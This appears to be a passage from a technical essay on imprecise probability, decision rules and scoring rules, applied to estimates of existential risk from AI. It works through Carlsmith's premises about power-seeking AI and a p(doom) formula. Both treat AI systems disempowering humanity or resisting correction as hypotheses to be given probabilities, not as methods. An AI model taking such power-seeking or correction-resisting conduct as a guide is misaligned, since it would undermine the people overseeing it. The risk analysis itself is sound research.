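Someone who prices catastrophe at 0.2 and safety at 0.8 therefore gives catastrophe a grade of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4. Deriving the grade from prices meets Cooke's demand for something observable, but the grade depends on the frame. If she splits safety into two outcomes priced at 0.4 each, catastrophe's grade rises to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.6, although its price is still 0.2.

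### What the maximum leaves out

The maximum does not depend on how many ways an event can happen. This matters little if one way is much more likely than the rest. Spohn's *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* presents a related system, ranking theory, as a model of uncertainty. Its ranks are whole numbers that measure disbelief. Dubois and Prade explain that these ranks can stand for orders of magnitude, with 3 for one in a thousand and 7 for one in ten million. If two events have these ranks, the chance that at least one of them happens is still about one in a thousand, so the maximum is almost equal to the combined chance.

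The loss is much greater when there are many similar causes. Suppose ten specialists each study a different cause of AI catastrophe and conclude that its probability is at most 5%. If no two causes can both be responsible, the total could be as high as 50%. An analyst who enters each 5% as a grade of 0.05 gets a possibility of only 0.05 for catastrophe from any of the ten. To allow for a total of 50%, she has to raise at least one grade to 0.5, and if she has no reason to treat the causes differently, she has to raise them all. Her upper probability for each cause is then ten times what the specialist reported.

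## One multi-step risk estimate worked in each formalism

A mass function can represent the ten specialists' reports without raising any of their estimates. The analyst puts a mass of 0.5 on "no catastrophe" and 0.05 on each of ten pairs, such as "no catastrophe or cause 1". Each cause then has a plausibility of 0.05, and catastrophe from any of the ten has a plausibility of 0.5. Possibility theory cannot reproduce these plausibilities because the ten pairs are not nested. Such differences also affect multi-step estimates, including many estimates of AI risk.

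### How the formalisms nest

Any possibility distribution can be rewritten as a mass function. Suppose three outcomes have grades of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The first outcome alone gets a mass of 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The first two together get 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, and all three together get the remaining 0.2. The plausibility of each outcome then equals its original grade. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) gives the general version of this conversion.

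A single probability distribution is also a special mass function, one that puts all its mass on individual outcomes. Individual outcomes are not nested, so a distribution that spreads its probability over two or more of them is never a possibility distribution.

Every mass function determines a credal set, but some credal sets match no mass function. Suppose an accident has three possible causes, and an investigator knows only that none of them has a probability above 1/2. Any two causes together must then have a probability of at least 1/2. To match these bounds, a mass function would need to put 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

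As Cuzzolin notes, a credal set can also represent information that no list of bounds on the probabilities of events can. For example, an assessor might know only that misuse of AI is at least twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as loss of control is. The probability of loss of control is then at most 1/3, while the probability of misuse could be anything from 0 to 1. Probabilities of 10% for misuse and 30% for loss of control fall within these ranges but contradict what she knows.

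Credal sets are therefore the most general of these formalisms. Belief functions come next, and possibility distributions and single probability distributions are two separate special cases of belief functions. This ordering applies to the bounds at one moment, and the rules for updating on new evidence can still differ. Shafer would reject treating Bel as a bound on a probability, but the calculations below do so to make the results comparable.

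### "Between 5% and 30%"

If the only question is whether a catastrophe happens (C) or not (S), a credal set can contain every distribution that gives C a probability from 5% to 30%. A mass function that assigns 0.05 to C, 0.70 to S and 0.25 to the whole frame {C, S} gives the same bounds. A possibility distribution must give C or S a grade of 1, so it can express "at most 30%" or "at least 5%", but not both.

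Destercke and colleagues point out that this restriction applies to every event, however many outcomes the frame contains. A richer frame still makes possibility theory more useful. An assessor could grade outcomes by the number of deaths:

| Deaths caused by AI | Grade |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a million | 1 |
| A million to a tenth of humanity | 0.3 |
| More than a tenth, but not everyone | 0.1 |
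| Everyone | 0.02 |

She has now said that the probability is no more than 30% for at least a million deaths, 10% for the loss of more than a tenth of humanity, and 2% for extinction. These upper bounds are informative, although the lower bound for all three is 0. A frame of dates can be slightly more informative, because the necessity that an event has happened by a given date may rise above 0 for late dates.

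She needs two possibility distributions to say "between 5% and 30%". One gives C a grade of 0.3 and S a grade of 1, which limits C to 30%. The other gives C a grade of 1 and S a grade of 0.95, which limits S to 95% and so keeps C at 5% or more. She then keeps only the probability distributions that satisfy both. Destercke and colleagues call such a pair a generalised p-box when its two distributions order the outcomes in compatible ways. They prove that a generalised p-box is a kind of belief function, so she could just as well use masses.

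### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the best-known estimates of AI risk, the probability that a certain kind of AI system will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, estimating each on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

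A group of superforecasters later answered the same questions. Their figures from May 2023 appear in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table also shows the result of widening each of Carlsmith's figures by ten percentage points either way, capped at 100%.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Widened | Superforecasters |
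|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 55–75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70–90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30–50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55–75% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30–50% | 5% |
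| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85–100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6–12.7%** | **0.2%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises.

With a credal set, the widened range runs from the product of the six lowest figures to the product of the six highest, because the product rises whenever any of its factors rises. This assumes that each probability could lie anywhere in its range regardless of the others. If the assessor knew of a connection between them, the range could narrow but not widen.

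With belief functions, the assessor gives the first premise a mass of 0.55 on "true", 0.25 on "false" and 0.20 on "true or false", assigns masses to the other five premises in the same way, and combines all six by Dempster's rule. The belief that the whole chain holds is the product of the masses on "true", or 1.6%. To get its plausibility, the assessor adds each premise's masses on "true" and "true or false", then multiplies the six sums, which gives 12.7%. Of the total mass, 87.3% supports at least one premise being false, and 11.0% is uncommitted.

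The bounds match those from the credal set, but Dempster's rule also requires the evidence for each premise to be independent of the evidence for the others. Stating the premises conditionally does not ensure this. If the only evidence for two premises is one witness who is 60% reliable, the belief in both is 0.6, but the rule would give 0.36.

Possibility theory can keep either the upper or the lower limits on the premises, but not both. Multiplying the upper limits puts the chain's probability between 0 and 12.7%. Keeping the lower limits instead puts it between 1.6% and 100%. If the grades are only a ranking, the assessor can use a rule that Cuzzolin gives, in which the possibility of two events together is the minimum of the possibility of one and the possibility of the other given the first. The chain then gets a grade of 0.5, the lowest of the six upper limits.

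The width of the range comes from the choice of ten points, which no evidence supports. Carlsmith tried low and high figures of his own and got products from about 1% to about 40%. To reach 40%, the six premises have to average about 86%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, a range nearly as wide as the one from adding and subtracting ten points.

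A Bayesian might object that the six figures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each true value were equally likely to be anywhere in its widened range, independently of the others, the product would fall between about 3% and 7.5% nine times out of ten. But someone too pessimistic about one premise may well be too pessimistic about the rest. Carlsmith ran a similar simulation and warned that it missed some correlations of this kind.

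### When to multiply and when to take the minimum

The gap between the product and the minimum grows with the length of the chain. If ten independent premises each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that all are true is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If each has a possibility of 0.6 and nothing makes the combination less possible than its parts, the possibility that all are true is still 0.6.

The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, explain how these results are related. If A has probability p, B has probability q, and nobody knows how they depend on each other, then

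max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q).

The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one, which gives the upper bound. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess, which gives the lower bound. If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has a probability of 0.7, the probability of both is between 0.5 and 0.7. If A and B are independent, it is 0.56.

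If ten premises each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that all are true lies between 0 and 0.6. It reaches the upper bound when the premises are either all true or all false, like ten alarms on one power supply that works 60% of the time. The probability is 0 if at least one premise is false in every possible case. Analysts who partly know how the premises depend on each other can describe that dependence with a copula, a function that links the probabilities of separate quantities to their joint probability.

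So the minimum is a safe upper limit on the probability of a chain, but not a safe lower limit. When two experts were each 66% confident in their own interval, the overlap was guaranteed a probability of only 32%, because the Fréchet lower bound is 0.66 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.32.

Multiplication is correct without any assumption of independence if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, because

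P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

by the definition of conditional probability. The engineers' new valve shows how much this matters. Multiplying its initial 0.25 by itself gives a probability of 1.6% that it sticks three times in a row. But each time it sticks, it becomes more likely to stick again, so the correct answer is 0.25 × 0.48 × 0.49, or 5.9%.

Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so he could validly multiply their probabilities. If he had estimated each probability separately and known nothing about how the premises depend on each other, the same six figures would have been consistent with any risk from 0 to 40%. The conditional wording also makes the estimate easy to revise. Someone who now considers the first premise true can delete it, which raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9% and the widened range to 2.9–16.9%.

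### Disputes over long arguments

People often object that arguments for AI risk have too many steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, gives a typical version of the objection, which is that such arguments are "just a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive". A defender may reply that every step is plausible.

The defender is in effect taking the minimum. Ten plausible steps limit how confidently anyone can reject the conclusion without more information, but they don't show that it is likely. The critic is in effect multiplying. The number of steps doesn't prove anything by itself, because anyone can split a step in two. If a premise has a probability of 40%, its two halves might have conditional probabilities of 80% and 50%. An assessor who gives each half 40% has reduced the total to 16% without learning anything.

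The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this sort of mistake is common. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticises an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% probability, so Trump's overall chance came to about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

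Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People don't revise their view of later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look improbable.

Trump went on to win, but a single surprise is weak evidence against a 2% forecast. The difference between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Trump's early successes were also evidence about the later stages. Even so, it does not discredit the method of splitting a question into stages. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, replied that its top forecasters did this all the time. Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had attacked, described the fallacy in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) as "a way to screw up predictive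 modeling". That seems fair, since the fault lies in the figures people multiply.

An assessor can check the estimate by merging some steps and estimating again. Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is 4.6%. If an assessor widens each probability by ten points in both directions, the range is 1.4–10.1%, close to the range for six premises. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

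The superforecasters' figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked about the whole argument. This looks like a clearer case of the fallacy, but the gap could also appear without anyone making a mistake, because each figure is a median across the group. Suppose three forecasters estimate two premises at 5% and 80%, 80% and 5%, and 5% and 5%. The median for each premise is 5%, and these medians multiply to 0.25%. But two of the three forecasters' own estimates multiply to 4%, so the median combined estimate is 4%.

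Breaking the argument into steps does show where people disagree. The first three premises together have a probability of 21% on Carlsmith's figures and 42% on the superforecasters'. If those three hold, the probability of the last three is 25% on Carlsmith's figures and 0.5% on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought the world was twice as likely to face a hard safety problem, but that such a problem was about fifty times less likely to end in an existential catastrophe. Part of that difference concerns values, because the sixth premise is about how bad it would be for AI systems to take power permanently. Without that premise, the overall estimates are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

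An assessor combining these views should keep each chain whole. Taking the lower and higher figures for each premise separately gives a range from 0.1% to 10.3%, which extends well beyond 0.2% and 5.1%. The upper end relies on both the superforecasters' view of whether a hard safety problem will arise and Carlsmith's view of where it would lead, though neither of them holds both views.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* represents disagreement with a second-order probability. It fits a distribution to estimates from people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, whose median is 9.15%. About a tenth of the fitted distribution lies above 17%, and a twentieth above 27%. This describes the spread of opinion well, but it treats the reviewers as a random sample from a larger population of experts. A few reviewers were also reluctant to divide the problem into the six premises, and assigning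 a probability or range to each premise cannot represent that objection.

### Several routes to one outcome

Carlsmith's product is a lower estimate of the total risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. He suggested adding a percentage point or two to account for this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one step in a pathway leaves other routes open, and they decline to estimate a total probability.

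A formula can include several routes by adding them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is badly aligned with human values, and p₄ that it resists correction even if it is well aligned.

Ranges need more care in this formula than in Carlsmith's because p₃ appears twice. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are both 1, p₃ is between 0.2 and 0.8, and p₄ is between 0.1 and 0.5. Choosing the worst value separately at each place gives 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. This calculation wrongly sets p₃ to 0.8 in one half of the formula and 0.2 in the other. With the same value in both places, the highest total is 0.9.

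Long lists of routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite of Yudkowsky's problem, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each. The Fréchet bounds for alternatives are

max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q).

If the specialists' ten causes are independent and each has a probability of exactly 5%, the total risk is 40%, but the maximum rule gives only 5%. Possibility theory's two rules therefore err in opposite directions: taking the minimum along a chain gives the highest risk the figures allow, while taking the maximum across routes gives the lowest.

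An assessor can also reverse the question and ask what has to go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith's structure may bias estimates downwards because it focuses on avoiding catastrophe rather than on reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If lasting safety required six achievements, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six would be 53%. The other 47% would include futures in which humanity missed an achievement but avoided catastrophe by luck.

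Carlsmith tried a positive version of his argument, but he only negated each premise and subtracted its probability from 100%. That version therefore cannot test for the bias that Lifland describes.

### The formalisms compared

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many numbers an assessor has to supply. Destercke and colleagues count n − 1 for a possibility distribution over n outcomes, and as many as 2ⁿ − 2 for a mass function or for lower bounds on every event. An assessor often needs far fewer. Carlsmith's chain has seven outcomes, because it can fail at any of six premises or hold throughout. Lower bounds on every event would take 126 numbers, but a lower and an upper bound on each premise take 12.

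Another advantage of belief functions is that analysts can simulate them by drawing sets at random according to their masses, whereas general credal sets usually require a search for the distributions that give the lowest and highest results.

| | Single-number probability | Credal set | Belief function | Possibility theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | One probability for each outcome | Any limits or comparisons that the evidence supports | Masses on sets of outcomes | A grade for each outcome, with at least one at 1 |
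| **Output for an event** | One number | Lower and upper probability | Bel and Pl | Nec and Pos, with Nec at 0 or Pos at 1 |
| **Complete ignorance** | No neutral setting; an even spread depends on the frame | Every distribution, giving 0 to 1 | All mass on the whole frame, giving 0 to 1 | Every grade at 1, giving 0 to 1 |
| **Numbers needed for 10 outcomes** | 9 | 1,022 for bounds on every event | Up to 1,022 | 9 |
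| **Main computing task** | Adding and multiplying | Searching for the lowest and highest values | Combining sets or simulating them | Sorting, then taking the maximum or minimum |
| **Carlsmith's chain, with widened premises** | 5.1%, from the original figures | 1.6% to 12.7% | 1.6% to 12.7% | 0 to 12.7% if multiplied; a grade of 0.5 by the minimum |

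## Choosing actions when the estimate is a range

When a risk has a single probability, the usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. If a minister is instead told that the risk of an AI catastrophe is between 1.6% and 12.7%, each action has a lowest and a highest expected value, and decision theorists disagree about how to compare the actions.

### One safeguard, five rules

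Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and is certain to prevent a loss of 100, and the evidence puts the probability of that loss between 0.001 and 0.25. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.1 at the lowest probability and 25 at the highest.

An assessor who follows maximin expected utility compares the worst expected result of each action. Buying costs 1, while not buying has an expected cost of 25 at worst, so she buys. An optimist who follows the opposite rule, maximax, compares the best expected results. Not buying then has an expected cost of only 0.1, so he does not buy. Maximin also fits the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn, because red has a 1/3 chance of winning while black could have no chance.

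The Hurwicz rule is a compromise that gives the worst expected result a weight of α and the best a weight of 1 − α. The assessor buys if

25α + 0.1(1 − α) > 1,

which is true whenever α is above about 3.6%. She has to be very optimistic to go without the safeguard.

Two other rules can leave several actions open. Maximality excludes an action only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility keeps an action only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Buying is better at 0.25 and worse at 0.001, so both rules allow either choice.

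| Rule | What the assessor compares | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst expected costs: 1 and 25 | Buy |
| Maximax | Best expected costs: 1 and 0.1 | Do not buy |
| Hurwicz | A weighted average of worst and best | Buy if α is above 3.6% |
| Maximality | The two actions at every probability | Either |
| E-admissibility | The best action at each probability | Either |

Troffaes (2007) notes in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. They can disagree when there are three. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs 0.7 and halves the loss, so its expected cost is 0.7 + 50p, where p is the probability of the loss. It beats the full safeguard only if p is below 0.006, and it beats having no safeguard only if p is above 0.014. No p meets both conditions, so the cheaper safeguard is never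 the best of the three and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality allows it, because neither alternative beats it at every p. E-admissibility seems more sensible here, because tossing a coin to choose between the full safeguard and none has an expected cost of 0.5 + 50p, which is always 0.2 lower than that of the cheaper safeguard.

Maximin can also select an option that is never the best. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, and maximin selects a sure payment of 2.35. At every probability in that range, at least one bet on offer has an expected value of 2.4 or more.

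### The break-even probability

An assessor often doesn't have to choose between these rules. The safeguard is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above the break-even point of 1%, which is the safeguard's cost divided by the loss it prevents. If the whole range is above 1%, as 1.6% to 12.7% is, she would buy it under every rule in the table, and if the whole range is below 1%, she would buy it under none of them. The rules disagree only when the range includes probabilities on both sides of 1%.

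This also shows which research would help. Narrowing the range from 0.1–25% to 2–25% would settle the decision, even though the range would be nearly as wide as before. The decision would remain unsettled if research instead narrowed the original range to 0.5–2%.

Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The break-even point likewise falls as the possible loss grows. If the safeguard still costs 1 but the possible loss is 10,000, the break-even point is 0.01%, and even the lower bound of 0.1% is ten times as high.

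The test is less helpful when the lower bound is 0, as it is in Walley's model for an event that has never happened and in any possibility distribution that gives safety a possibility of 1. Such a range can lie entirely below the break-even point of an expensive safeguard, but never entirely above that of a safeguard that costs anything, so an assessor who uses maximality never has to buy one. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help even if the risk is negligible has a similar effect, because it excludes any policy whose only benefit is to reduce that risk.

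### Decisions with possibility grades

Possibility theory has its own rules for cases where an assessor can rank outcomes but cannot average them. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, discuss a pessimistic and an optimistic criterion. If π(s) is the possibility of a state s, and u(s) is the value of an action's result in that state, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

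pessimistic value = the minimum over all states of max(1 − π(s), u(s))

optimistic value = the maximum over all states of min(π(s), u(s)).

A bad result lowers the pessimistic value only to the extent that it is possible. In the safeguard example, the loss has a possibility of 0.25 and its absence a possibility of 1. If the loss has a value of 0, paying for the safeguard 0.99, and losing nothing 1, then going without the safeguard has a pessimistic value of 0.75 and an optimistic value of 1, while buying it has a value of 0.99 on both criteria. The pessimistic criterion therefore favours buying the safeguard and the optimistic criterion favours going without it, as maximin and maximax do. When the assessor knows nothing, every state has a possibility of 1, and the pessimistic criterion amounts to judging each action by its worst result, as Dubois and Prade explain in *Possibility Theory as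 a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*.

These calculations compare degrees of possibility with degrees of value, so the two need a common scale. *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012) states this assumption explicitly. The difficulty is easier to see with labels than with numbers, because the assessor has to decide whether an outcome is "surprising" enough to make up for being "very costly".

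The criteria also ignore many differences between plans. Suppose two plans both leave a catastrophe with a possibility of 0.25, and one of them also wastes 20 when no catastrophe happens. Without a catastrophe, their results have values of 1 and 0.8, but both plans have a pessimistic value of 0.75, so the pessimistic criterion ranks them equally. An assessor can break the tie with the optimistic criterion, which gives 1 and 0.8. *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012) discusses this method and a finer one by Hélène Fargier and Régis Sabbadin, which replaces the minimum and maximum with comparisons that move to the next-worst or next-best results when there is a tie.

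Dubois and colleagues intend their criteria for decisions that people make only once, so the results can't average out over many repetitions. They imagine a lottery whose prize changes from a seaside trip to a less attractive trip to the mountains. Someone who uses these criteria either thinks winning is implausible and values the ticket as before, or thinks it is plausible and values the ticket as much as the mountain trip. That may be a fair description of how people think about a single lottery, but it is a poor way to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, because a large cut in the probability of catastrophe can leave a plan's value unchanged.

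### When both options could end in catastrophe

Maximin gave a clear answer for the safeguard because buying it had a known cost and no danger. Many decisions about AI don't have such an option. Suppose a government is considering whether to deploy an AI system that would help contain engineered pandemics. Deploying the system may cause a catastrophe, and delaying may allow a catastrophic pandemic that the system would have stopped. Either catastrophe would be a loss of 100, and the evidence puts the probability of each between 0.1% and 25%.

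The worst expected loss is now 25 for both options, so maximin ranks them equally. If one analyst raises the upper bound for the pandemic to 26%, maximin favours deployment, but if another then raises the upper bound for the AI system to 27%, it favours delay. The decision depends entirely on these two upper bounds, which are probably the figures with the least evidence behind them. Because the lower bounds are equal, the Hurwicz rule also ranks the options by their upper bounds alone. Maximality and E-admissibility allow both options.

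If the bounds for both catastrophes are vacuous, each option has a worst-case expected loss of 100, so any small additional loss decides between them. If delay also loses 1 in ordinary benefits, its worst case is 101 and maximin favours deployment, the same choice it would make if both catastrophes were ignored.

The assessor can sometimes do better by estimating the difference between the two risks. Suppose both depend on how well governments prepare for emergencies, and delay is two percentage points riskier than deployment under every distribution in her credal set. The risk might then range from 0.1% to 23% for deployment and from 2.1% to 25% for delay. These ranges overlap almost completely, but deployment is better under every distribution, so maximality selects it. A panel that reported only the two ranges would omit the two-point difference, which is needed to choose between the options.

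### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no way of acting on a range is acceptable, so a perfectly rational person would always have precise probabilities. In his example, the probability of some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, is between 0.1 and 0.8. A bookmaker offers a person two bets, one immediately after the other, and tells her about both in advance. She cares only about money.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
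|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| **Bet B** | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| **Both bets** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so maximality and E-admissibility seem to allow her to refuse each of them. But if she refuses both, she misses the certain gain of 5 she would get by taking both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking at any probability below 0.6 and bet B at any probability above 0.4.

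Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. On his view, she has no settled preference between taking a bet and refusing it, and she need not use the same probability for both decisions. Elga finds this implausible for someone who knows that both bets are coming, though he admits he has no further argument.

Elga also rejects several ways to rule out the double refusal. She could bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range, but if her evidence does not support an exact probability, it would be odd for it to support exact betting odds. She could narrow her range to fit each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could plan for both bets and keep to the plan, but Elga objects that bet B offers her the same money whether or not she has already refused bet A, and money is all she cares about.

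Another reply is that maximin already gives the right answer if she thinks ahead. If she has accepted bet A, accepting bet B guarantees her 5, while refusing it leaves a worst expected result of −5. If she has refused bet A, accepting bet B has a worst expected result of −7.5, so she would refuse it and get 0. So at the start she is choosing between 5 and 0, and she accepts both bets. Elga (2012) concedes this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He adds that maximin has other strange results, such as requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

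For example, seeing White's painted coin widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose a bet pays 15 if the coin landed heads and loses 10 if it landed tails. Before looking, a follower of maximin expects to gain 2.5 from the bet. After looking, she would refuse it and gain nothing, so she would pay up to 2.5 not to look.

Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that agents who follow maximin always accept at least one of Elga's bets if they are sure that they will choose rationally later, remember what they have done and keep the same view of H. Under the same conditions, maximality and E-admissibility still permit agents to refuse both bets.

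Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise probabilities can predict their own choices in this way. Many people would waver and then decide on a whim if offered, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains in London on a distant date. A person who cannot predict how she will respond to bet B cannot take that response into account when considering bet A. Mahtani thinks replies based on plans or sequences of choices fit such people better, provided their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

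For public decisions, planning seems a good enough answer. A ministry can consider two related policies as a package, and unlike Elga's bettor, it has reasons to keep to a published plan even when doing so saves no money. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also conclude that Elga assumes too much about sequences of decisions and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose rationally.

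### Over-caution, paralysis and licence

Considering policies together also prevents some of the over-caution that maximin can cause. Suppose six possible causes could each lead to the same loss of 100, each has a probability of up to 25%, and a safeguard against each costs 20. An assessor who considers the causes one at a time compares the cost of 20 with a highest expected loss of 25, and buys all six safeguards, spending 120 to prevent a loss of 100. If she had applied maximin to the six safeguards as a package, she would have rejected it.

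Price discusses the related worry that if tiny probabilities of disaster matter, people could use them to prohibit almost anything. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the worry about small probabilities but leaves a problem with wide ranges. A danger can have a high upper bound on its probability just because nobody has studied it, and someone who follows maximin would then give up more to avoid it than to avoid a well-understood danger with a probability of 10%.

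Maximality gives too little guidance. A forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, explains that the rule permits any option unless the person prefers another to it. When the range includes the break-even point, the rule permits both acting and not acting. A greater danger here than paralysis is that officials will do what they already wanted to do. A minister could deploy a system to please its developer and cite the 0.1%, or delay it to please the developer's critics and cite the 25%. Anyone who wants more freedom can widen the range by consulting another expert whose estimate is more extreme.

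A department could limit this by choosing a Hurwicz weight in advance and using it for every decision. The weight would be as arbitrary as the midpoint that Elga criticises, since no evidence about AI can show how cautious a government should be. But voters could see and object to it, and ministers could not change it to suit each case.

### Requiring more confidence as the stakes rise

The economist and philosopher Brian Hill thinks that the size of the range should depend on the decision. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a person should have in a probability judgement before relying on it.

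The assessor starts with nested credal sets. She might put the probability of a loss at 0.5% as a best guess, at 0.2% to 3% with moderate confidence, and at 0.1% to 25% with high confidence. If a safeguard costs $1 and prevents a loss of $100, she can rely on her best guess, which gives an expected loss of 50 cents, so she does not buy it. If the safeguard costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of $100 billion, she uses the widest set. Under maximin, she compares the cost with the highest expected loss in that set, $25 billion, and buys the safeguard, although the ratio of cost to loss is the same.

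Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that this dependence on stakes is reasonable. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least ten black ones. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but much more than ten cents for one that pays $1. These prices do not expose her to a Dutch book. The usual arguments for credal sets assume that her prices would be proportional to the prize, but Hill sees no reason why rationality should require that.

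The proposal also separates evidence from caution. If one panel reports a range of 25% to 75% and another reports 0 to 100%, the first may have more evidence, or it may just be more willing to risk being wrong. An ordinary credal set does not show which. On Hill's approach, experts supply the whole series of sets, and ministers make the value judgement of how much confidence a given decision requires. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) applies the idea to climate policy, where scientific assessments already report confidence separately from probability.

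This is a sensible division of labour, but experts who struggled to justify one range now have to justify several and say how confident they are in each. Hill's approach also still needs a rule such as maximin or maximality to choose an action once the stakes have determined the set. It doesn't make the hardest decisions about AI any easier, because no stakes are higher than human extinction. A minister deciding whether to deploy a system that might cause it would have to use the widest set, which would leave her with the same ties between actions and the same freedom to choose among them as before. The approach helps more with smaller decisions, such as whether to pay for another round of safety tests, where she could rely on a narrower range.

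## Eliciting and scoring bounded estimates

Hill's approach requires several ranges from experts, and every other decision rule requires at least one. A minister who receives a range will want to know whether the experts reported what they believe and whether their earlier ranges were accurate. Scoring rules help with both when forecasts are single probabilities, but ranges are much harder to score.

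### How a score can reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 10% and another gives it 40%. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.6² = 0.36. If it does not, they are 0.01 and 0.16.

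If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She cannot change the first part, and the second is smallest when q equals p. If she believes 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.09, reporting 0% gives 0.10 and reporting 40% gives 0.18. A score is strictly proper if the honest report always has a lower expected penalty than any other report.

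Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.1 + 0.8q, and she would do best to report 0. Forecasters scored this way would learn to report 0 for every disaster they consider unlikely.

De Finetti turned to scores partly because people can quote betting prices strategically. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), describe a bookmaker who must quote a price to a gambler who already knows the answer. If he has to buy and sell at one price, he does best to quote 0 or 1. If he can quote separate prices, as on Walley's interpretation, he can protect himself by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1. His bounds are then vacuous even if he knows a good deal about the event, because he chose them to guard against the gambler.

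Proper scores assume that forecasters care only about their average result. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a score that is proper for such forecasters can fail to be proper for those who dislike risk. Suppose an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success and will receive $1 minus her Brier penalty. If she values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the last, she does best to report about 69%.

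### Why ranges resist scoring

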